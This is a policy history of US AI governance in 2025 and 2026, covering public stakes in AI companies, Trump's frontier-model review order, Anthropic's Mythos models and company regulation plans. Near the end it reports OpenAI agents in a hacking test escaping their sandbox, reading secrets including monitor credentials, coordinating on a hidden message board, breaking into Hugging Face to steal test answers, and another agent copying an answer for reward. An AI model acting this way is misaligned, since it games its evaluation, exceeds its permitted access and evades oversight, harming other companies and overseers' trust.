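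Wang held to this position after the paper. In a written statement to a House committee on 9 April, *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025), he endorsed Trump's goal of "global AI dominance" and proposed a National AI Data Reserve to pool the government's data. On 1 May he said AI might have a "winner-take-all sort of dynamic", according to CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025).

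All of this is consistent with the paper's opposition to a Manhattan Project, since Wang never asked for one. The paper also recommends that America adopt AI weapons and make more of its own chips. But Wang's rhetoric undermines the paper's advice. The paper warns that states will sabotage a rival that seems to be seeking dominance, and a Chinese official who read Wang's testimony would have seen him recommend it.

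The paper calls computing power the dominant factor in AI performance and recommends that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". In April, by contrast, Wang compared AI to a laptop, saying that the government should regulate harmful uses and not the machine. In May he said that people had put too much weight on computing power, and that data and algorithms mattered too. His May remarks are compatible with the paper's chip controls if those controls are meant only to keep chips from terrorists, but the laptop comparison is hard to reconcile with the paper's call to restrict access to any model that could help design weapons of mass destruction.

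Wang's business explains the difference in emphasis. His company, Scale, sold data, and in his testimony he named Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Pentagon as customers. More public spending on data would have helped Scale, while a single state project might have replaced several of its customers with one. Three months after the paper came out, he joined Meta's effort to build superintelligence.

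### From a secret laboratory to public shares

The Trump administration favoured the Manhattan Project as a comparison for AI development. In March 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project" (Semafor, *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence*, 2025). On 24 November Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as comparable to the wartime project in urgency and ambition.

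The order directs the Department of Energy to join its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train models on them, and use AI agents to speed up research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem. The order does not make AGI a goal or nationalise anything, and the Genesis Mission is closer to Wang's data reserve than to the work at Los Alamos. The order also provides no new money, which only Congress can appropriate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organisations that agreed to take part that December.

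In 2026 the discussion turned to ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, announced a plan for a 50% public stake in each of the big AI companies, and in the first week of June Sam Altman asked to see him. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reported that Altman supported a public stake, but not one that large. That Friday Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership with the American public". *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out.

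By July, Altman's alternative specified that each leading developer would give the government 5% of its shares, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to *从自由放任到提前审查，美国政府对AI监管态度缘何U型转变？* (高, 2026). The article adds that the talks were still conceptual, that the model was Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, and that Congress might have to approve any deal.

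Sanders had introduced his bill on 18 June. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes a one-time 50% tax that companies would pay in stock. A 5% annual dividend on $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. At the same dividend rate, a 5% stake in the same companies would pay each American about $100 a year.

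The larger difference is control. Under the bill, a seven-member commission would use its votes to block company decisions it thought harmful, and Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. An owner of 5% can be outvoted on everything but still loses money whenever a regulator delays a product, so a small stake could make the government more reluctant to regulate. Sanders's fund would have the same conflict of interest on a larger scale, but it would also have the power to act against its own profits.

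### Old convictions in new proposals

| Proposal | Form | Where commercial interest points |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Direction, perhaps part-ownership, in secret | Unclear: he launched an AGI investment fund with the essay, and a state project could enrich chip suppliers but cost laboratories' shareholders |
| US-China commission, November 2024 | Funding and direction | Towards the project for contractors; one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, advised the head of Palantir, a defence supplier |
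| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Funding and coordination | Towards it for AI and chip companies, which gain a customer and keep their independence |
| 5% stake, 2026 | Ownership without control | Mixed for OpenAI: it gives up shares but gains a powerful ally |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | Ownership with control | Strongly against it for the companies; Sanders has no business at stake |

Most of these were new proposals from people whose trust in the state had not changed. The US-China commission's job is to look for security risks in America's economic relationship with China, so it predictably saw AGI as a race. Sanders had favoured public ownership for decades, but his remedy did change. In late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, he called for a halt to all data-centre construction. His new remedy, a fund that pays out AI profits, would give voters a reason to want more data centres.

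Altman had proposed a much larger version of his single 5% payment in a March 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything". Under that plan, large companies would give 2.5% of their value to a public fund every year, in shares, which would add up to roughly 22% after ten years. He had therefore supported public ownership before OpenAI had a chatbot, and politics better explains the timing of the 2026 offer. Sherri Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, describes the talks as an attempt to ease pressure over the risks of AI and over who gets the profits.

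Trump's interest in AI shares also continued an earlier practice. In August 2025 his administration converted grants to the chip-maker Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company, and by May 2026 he was saying he should have asked for more. Republicans have changed their position more than he has, since they used to treat state shareholdings as socialism.

Schmidt comes closest to a real change of view, but the change was limited. From 2021 on he wanted the government to spend heavily to keep America ahead of China, and he still did in 2025. Fortune (2025) described the exhibition his think tank ran in June 2025 as expressing his belief that AI, business and national defence belong together. In March 2025, however, he added that America should not try to lead by so much that China felt its survival was at risk, which is hard to reconcile with "strategic victory".

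Schmidt has invested in many AI companies and founded a maker of military drones, so he gains from public spending and would probably lose from a state takeover of the laboratories. These interests would explain his opposition to a Manhattan Project for AI, but not his use of an argument that also counts against private races for superintelligence. In August 2025 he and Selina Xu partly applied that argument to the private races, writing in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI and should pay more attention to practical uses, as China did.

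## The White House moves towards reviewing frontier models, 2026

President Trump began his second term by cancelling Biden's order on AI. He was due to sign a version of his own order on 21 May 2026 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. On 2 June he signed the order, which invited developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Little else changed in those twelve days, which makes it easier to separate causes that usually occur together. Ten days after the signing, his Commerce Department issued the directive that made Anthropic switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

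### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

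A developer gains from making its model sound powerful, so tests by the British government are better evidence than the developer's own claims. The AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The task has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected networks but not necessarily to a bank. According to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the institute reported in mid-May that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts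 and had taken over a second network, which no earlier model had done.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building an attack that exploits it. On an index that combines about fifteen tests, mostly of the second skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (margin of error 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, was about three months ahead. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Companies with access to Mythos reported far more serious flaws than before, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so more searching may explain much of the increase. In the program curl, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

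Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called financial executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

### An order postponed, then signed

On 4 May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an order on vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the options included a formal review, but that some officials wanted only early access for the government, with no power to stop a release. Two days later Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, said on television that such models should come out "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The Food and Drug Administration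 decides which medicines companies may sell, so Hassett was describing licensing.

The draft that reached Trump was much milder. It would have let developers choose to give government agencies access to a model up to 90 days before sharing it with other partners. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives. Instead he told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

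Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, described the text as nearly identical to the leaked May draft. The main difference was a review window of 30 days instead of 90. 高 reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, called the shorter window a "game changer" because a laboratory can do its normal release preparations during a 30-day review.

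### The order beside Biden's

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory reporting, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Models covered | The largest training runs | Models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold |
| What the government receives | Notice of training runs and the results of the company's own safety tests | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
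| Risks covered | National security, civil rights and privacy | Cyberattacks |
| Power to block a release | None | None, and the text rules out creating one under its review section |

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered". The developer and the government then jointly choose which trusted partners get early access, so that hospitals, banks and utilities can fix their systems before attackers can use an equally capable model.

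Both orders reflect the idea that the government should learn what a powerful model can do before the public gets it. Trump's is weaker because developers can ignore it without breaking any rule, and it covers fewer risks. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump's order goes further in one respect, because it lets officials examine the model itself, whereas Biden's asked for the company's own test results.

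Even that was not entirely new, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American AI Safety Institute, had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, Goldman reported. CSIS doubted that the order would change developers' behaviour, because the main developers already had testing agreements with the centre. The administration had also weakened the agencies that were to do the work. It had cut the staff of the main civilian cybersecurity agency by a third and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

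### Anthropic's models and OpenAI's, June and July

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with strong safeguards against misuse, alongside the more capable Mythos 5. On 12 June it received the directive that barred all foreigners from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the danger, but the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

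Export controls normally restrict what leaves the country, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this their first known use of this kind. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* traced the directive to warnings from Amazon and other companies. According to the trade publication Capacity, officials had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the models voluntarily. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let about 100 approved agencies and companies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic agreed to widen its safeguards, so that Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older, weaker model, 高 reported. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

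On 25 June, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company before a launch. About 20 companies got access the next day. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had not expected them to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July.

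Officials did not use the June order's procedure in either case, because the classified tests did not exist yet. For a few weeks the government was deciding who could use particular models. Biden's order had not given it that power, and Trump had expressly declined to create it in his.

### Trump's statements from July to December

According to 高, Trump said on 2 July that AI needed some guardrails but as little interference as possible, and that the government would quickly stop a bad actor, as it had in a recent case. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super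 Intelligence Force, under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

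These statements clash more in tone than in content. Someone can dismiss extinction from AI as a fantasy and still think a model that breaks into banks is a problem, or accept voluntary guardrails while rejecting binding rules. The June directive was binding, but Trump spoke of it as action against one offender. He has consistently opposed general duties on developers but been willing to intervene case by case. In 2026 he intervened more often, and earlier in a model's life.

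### What the cancelled signing rules out

People have offered five explanations for the turn: Mythos, the departure of Sacks, hostility to Anthropic, public opinion before the midterm elections, and lobbying by technology leaders. Between the morning of 21 May and 2 June, Trump refused to sign an order and then signed almost the same one. In that time Mythos's capabilities did not change, Sacks remained out of office, the Pentagon remained in dispute with Anthropic, and voters had little time to change their minds. None of these four factors could have caused the refusal by itself.

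Lobbying may explain why the White House postponed signing the executive order. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump between the Wednesday night and the Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Sacks feared the review would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Some of the sources for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) attributed the delay to several chief executives being unable to attend. But Kahn reported that executives were already travelling to Washington, and Trump himself objected to the order's content.

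The callers probably did not have to change Trump's mind. One of Axios's sources said that he "just hates regulation", which matches his record. The industry was not united, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary review. Musk's call is awkward for him if Kahn is right about its purpose. In 2024 he had supported SB 1047, a far stricter bill, and in the month of the call his company xAI had agreed to let the government test its models.

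Lobbying explains the delay and the 60 days that Sacks gained, but not why Trump signed anything. CSIS concluded from the signed text that those who want AI to advance as fast as possible were still in charge. Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist and former counsel to Vice-President Vance, read the same text and thought that Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war", according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Cooksey's reading fits the drafts better. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credited Sacks with keeping the review voluntary and pushing for the clause against licensing. The May draft already contained both, so he did not gain them through the cancellation, although he may have won them earlier.

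**Mythos** is the best explanation of why there was an order to sign at all. The order deals only with hacking, the field in which the model had surprised people, and Hassett named Mythos when he explained the plan. However, one source told Axios that officials had begun work on a related testing framework before Anthropic announced the model (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*). Mythos probably made a plan that some officials already wanted more urgent and brought it to the president's attention.

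**Sacks's departure** came twelve days before the Mythos announcement, so the two are hard to separate by date. Reuters reported on 26 March that he was stepping down because his time as a special government employee had ended, and that he would co-chair the president's council of science advisers. The law limits such employees to 130 days. Critics at the Revolving Door Project objected that he had stayed well beyond that, but Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, explained that he had not served the days consecutively. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week, wrote that he was "pushed out". That is possible, but it is an inference about motive. The days did not have to be consecutive, which left some freedom over when he stopped, and he had just broken ranks by calling for an end to the Iran war.

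Sacks, the main opponent of the policy, lost his post in late March but kept much of his influence. He attended briefings on the order in May, then helped to stop it and to shorten its window. His absence from daily work may have let colleagues get a draft as far as Trump's desk.

The administration was **hostile to Anthropic**. In February the company refused to drop contract terms that prohibited the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred it from federal contracts. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a California court found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court let a parallel one stand in September. Officials also dismissed the new head of the federal testing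 centre, a former Anthropic employee, within days of his appointment. Kahn reported that they stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies but did not examine OpenAI's wider release of GPT-5.5 as closely. Security concerns could explain some of that difference, since Epoch AI found that Mythos was much better than GPT-5.5 at building attacks.

Hostility to Anthropic does not explain the June order well, because the order applies to every developer and Anthropic wanted it. The White House had also been looking for ways around the Pentagon's designation so that agencies could use Mythos. Hostility may explain why the directive of 12 June was so abrupt, but the warning behind it came partly from Amazon, an Anthropic investor and a partner in Project Glasswing. OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, faced restrictions two weeks later, though it received a request before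 its launch rather than an order afterwards, as Anthropic had. Anthropic's refusal to pause voluntarily could explain this difference just as well as hostility could.

**Public opinion** may have made some gesture attractive to Trump, but it did not decide the terms. It favoured much stricter oversight than he adopted. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block those that threaten national security. In the week of the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists asked him to make such tests a condition of release, but he cancelled the signing.

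The events of the autumn fit an electoral motive better. Trump signed the Accord five weeks before the midterms and announced the task force the following week. But the White House set the December deadlines a month after his party lost the midterms. By then it had a different political reason to act, because a Democratic Congress might otherwise write binding rules.

### Four officials who saw the same evidence

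Sacks, Bessent, Hegseth and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, belonged to the same party, served the same president and knew what Mythos could do, but 高 describes three camps among them. Hegseth thought that foreign enemies could turn frontier models into weapons, and urged stricter limits. Sacks wanted innovation and open competition. Bessent and Wiles preferred a middle course, in which companies would voluntarily give the government an early look at their models.

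All four belonged to the same party, so their offices explain the split better than party does. Bessent is responsible for the financial system and would have to deal with a wave of automated break-ins there, and the order put his department in charge of a new clearing house for software flaws. Wiles had to hold together a coalition of technology donors and voters who distrust them. When Hassett compared AI models with medicines, she replied in public that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers", but she still supported the voluntary review.

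Hegseth's two positions are consistent in that both give the Pentagon more say. He objected when a company tried to limit the armed forces' use of its model, and he wanted limits on who else could have such models. A national security memorandum of 6 June similarly gives the government more control over its suppliers. According to Klare, it allows the government to end contracts with those that repeatedly act against its policy.

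Sacks changed his position slightly. He reportedly told colleagues in May that he would not oppose a voluntary review, then fought the 90-day version, and dropped his opposition when the period was cut to 30 days, the Brennan Center noted. He was bargaining over what Sabatier's framework calls secondary aspects, and he still objected to licensing. An investor who sees delay as the main drawback can reach that position without doubting the tests of Mythos. The evidence seems to have made AI more urgent for all four without changing what each wanted from it.

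### Executives who asked for rules

By late June, some in the industry were complaining about the administration it had backed. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier AI companies told Politico they considered the improvised controls more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. The executives spoke anonymously, so readers cannot check how many of them had personally backed Trump or opposed Biden's order.

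The complaint that people attribute to Marc Andreessen, the best-known investor in this story, came from Mike Masnick of Techdirt. Masnick, whom The Week also quoted, recalled that Andreessen had protested against voluntary testing under Biden and then "went all in for Trump". Masnick judged Trump's plan stricter than the one Andreessen had rejected. He was fair to point out the irony, but it is not evidence that Andreessen had come to prefer Biden's rules.

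Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed the administration to write down a process for reviewing new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It had taken this position before the directive and kept it when the government used a similar power against its newest products. OpenAI made a narrower request, for a predictable version of the voluntary review it had already favoured in May.

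The unnamed executives could have made their complaint without changing their minds. Suppose an investor prefers no rules to clear rules, and clear rules to unpredictable intervention. He opposed Biden in 2024, when the choice appeared to be between no rules and clear rules. By 2026 the choice was between clear rules and unpredictable intervention, so he asked for clear rules, though his preferences were the same. To show a real change, he would have to support a binding review when the government was offering to leave him alone.

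The trade groups gave no sign of that. When Trump signed the order, the head of the Information Technology Industry Council praised "voluntary frameworks rather than regulation", CIO Dive reported. Both supporters and opponents of more oversight dislike unpredictability. By August Senate Democrats, who wanted more, were using the word "unpredictable" themselves, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*.

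Adam Thierer had blamed Biden's order for politicising AI, and he did not change his mind about it in 2026. He called the June order a win for the "military-industrial complex", and after Anthropic's models went offline he said the vetting was "not voluntary at all", according to the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He also objected that the government could pull the products of "politically unfavored actors" from the market on a Friday afternoon. The events of June gave him a further reason to distrust official discretion, whichever party held office.

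## Company leaders ask for binding rules and a slower pace, 2026

In the summer of 2026, while the White House was improvising restrictions on frontier models, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating those models. By November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the law to limit how fast companies could develop AI. Technology executives had also asked for strict rules in 2023, but in 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft argued against such rules. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some of their own work, so what they asked for can be compared with what they gave up.

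### Anthropic stops promising to pause

Early in 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause AI development and deployment if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework it had followed since September 2023 that set the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the pause would apply if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case.

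Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

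Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a published safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviews. The risk reports are due every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company had given up hard barriers and would rely on its own judgement of whether a model's benefits exceeded its risks. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he gave the company credit for breaking the commitment openly, which he preferred to breaking it silently later.

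A company can want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone because of competition. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two laboratories each get 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both get more if both slow down than if both race. Now suppose a law reduces the payoff for racing by 3. Racing then yields 1 if the other laboratory slows down and −1 if it races, so slowing down is better in both cases. A laboratory in this position can sincerely ask for the law and still refuse to slow down before it exists.

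The February revision and Amodei's later requests for rules fit this reasoning, but the timing is less flattering to Anthropic. A promise to pause is easy to keep while the dangerous level is far away, and Anthropic withdrew its promise six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability alarmed the White House. It did keep that model from the public, so it was still willing to give up sales, but it no longer offered a rule that outsiders could hold it to. By 26 May it had revised the policy three more times, according to its published version history.

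### From transparency to a power to block

In January 2026 Amodei still wanted transparency laws first and binding rules later. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". In June he decided that the evidence now existed. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

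Amodei explained his earlier position without saying it had been wrong. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was clear that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but not what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then could have forced companies to do pointless work without addressing the real dangers. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own scaling policy, where following a rigid list could mean spending 95% of the effort on requirements of little value. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including SB 53 in California and similar laws in New York and Illinois, to gather the evidence for better-targeted rules.

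Amodei's position is conditional, and there is good evidence that he did not invent it afterwards. In his 2024 letters on SB 1047, he objected to penalties for poor precautions when nobody knew which precautions worked. The January essay set out the sequence three months before Mythos Preview. But he had named no test result that would trigger the move to binding rules, which left the timing to his own judgement.

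The condition had also probably not been met in full. Mythos Preview was strong evidence about cyberattacks, but Amodei wrote only that the risks from biological weapons "may soon follow" and that those from loss of control "may not be far behind". By his 2024 standard, he should have waited until researchers understood those dangers better before asking for compulsory tests of them. He argued instead that Mythos proved that AI models are, in general, tools of national strategic consequence. That is a reasonable inference, but supporters of SB 1047 had made a similar one two years earlier from weaker evidence.

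Even if Amodei was right about the evidence in 2024, waiting for clearer evidence may have been the wrong policy, because laws take time to pass. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that SB 53, a light transparency law, came almost three years after ChatGPT launched, while Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years. If a binding law takes three years and the danger arrives two years after the evidence becomes clear, waiting for clear evidence leaves people unprotected for a year. Amodei partly conceded the point in June, when he worried that the first official steps were at least a year behind the technology.

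His request was nevertheless riskier than Altman's 2023 request for licences, which senators of both parties had welcomed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* judged that the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering and predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

### Three models for a regulator

Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published their own plans within about five weeks of Amodei's. Each of the three modelled his plan on an existing institution: the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft; the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision; or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

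| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Federal Aviation Administration | FINRA | International Atomic Energy Agency, among others |
| Who would judge | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises and inspects | A standards body that the industry funds and the federal government oversees | A US-led international forum of governments and independent experts |
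| Duty before release | Compulsory testing | Voluntary sharing up to 30 days before release, perhaps compulsory later | Certification against common standards |
| Means of enforcement | The government blocks the release | At first none; later, perhaps, exclusion from the market | Loss of access to frontier models and markets |

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* stresses how much the three leaders had in common. They all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and none wanted a broad crackdown on AI. But only Amodei's plan would give a government, from the first day, the power to stop a release.

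Hassabis's plan won the widest support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box endorsed it, Fortune (2026) reported, and Altman and Elon Musk praised it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Endorsing it committed them to little that was new, because its first stage resembled the voluntary 30-day review that President Trump had already ordered. But the plan could become much stricter, because the body could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if it found a major risk, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

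Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The White House was receptive. Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a plan on the same model and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom are former federal AI officials.

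Altman's plan would be the hardest to enforce. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) observed that outsiders see little of what happens when a company trains a model in a data centre, whereas inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept the companies' offer only if officials and civil society also took part and the results were binding.

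Altman had moved some way back towards his 2023 position, since he now wanted a forum to govern the laboratories and guard against "unsafe racing". He did not ask for the American licence he had once proposed, and the forum would rely on companies and countries wanting access to the best models. He had already raised the idea with world leaders at the G7 summit on 17 June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), so the security breach that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July cannot explain it. The summit discussion came five days after the government's directive against Anthropic's models, so a wish for more predictable rules could explain the proposal as well as fear of the technology could.

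### The breach at Hugging Face

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws, without the filters that normally stop customers from using a model for attacks. The models worked in a closed environment and could reach outside software only through an internal server. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, moved through the company's research network and reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold the answers to the exercises. They then used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to break in and take the answers from Hugging Face's database.

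Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders before it knew where they came from. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also entered a customer's account at another company, Modal Labs.

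OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May staff saw an agent leaving messages for others on an improvised message board, and other agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the message board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 19 July, two days before OpenAI's public disclosure, agents broke into part of the company's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

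The investigators also found that OpenAI's training may have encouraged this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program. It exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success.

The breach is better evidence of danger than a company's announcement of a powerful new model, because OpenAI gained nothing by looking careless, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it. The kind of danger the breach revealed remains unclear. OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, and it had removed some of their safeguards. That is only partly reassuring, because a system that will break into another company to pass a test might do much worse for a more important goal.

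People who knew the same facts drew opposite conclusions about policy. Amodei concluded that the whole industry had to slow down. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said in OpenAI's announcement that the incident proved "a point we've long believed", that safety needs open collaboration and broad access to AI for every defender. Hugging Face had used open models to investigate the attack, and its business depends on people sharing them. The attack seems to have strengthened each man's existing view about who should have powerful AI.

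### Altman after the breach

In 2023 Altman dismissed the open letter calling for a pause as "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Forkast. After the breach he told a podcast that it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. On 29 July he told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed this need with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

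The breach is a likely cause of this change of tone. On 15 July OpenAI's policy chief praised state laws as steps towards a national standard in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Two weeks later OpenAI was helping to draft a statement on slowing AI down. Altman's reason was also specific to the breach, which reflected badly on his own company.

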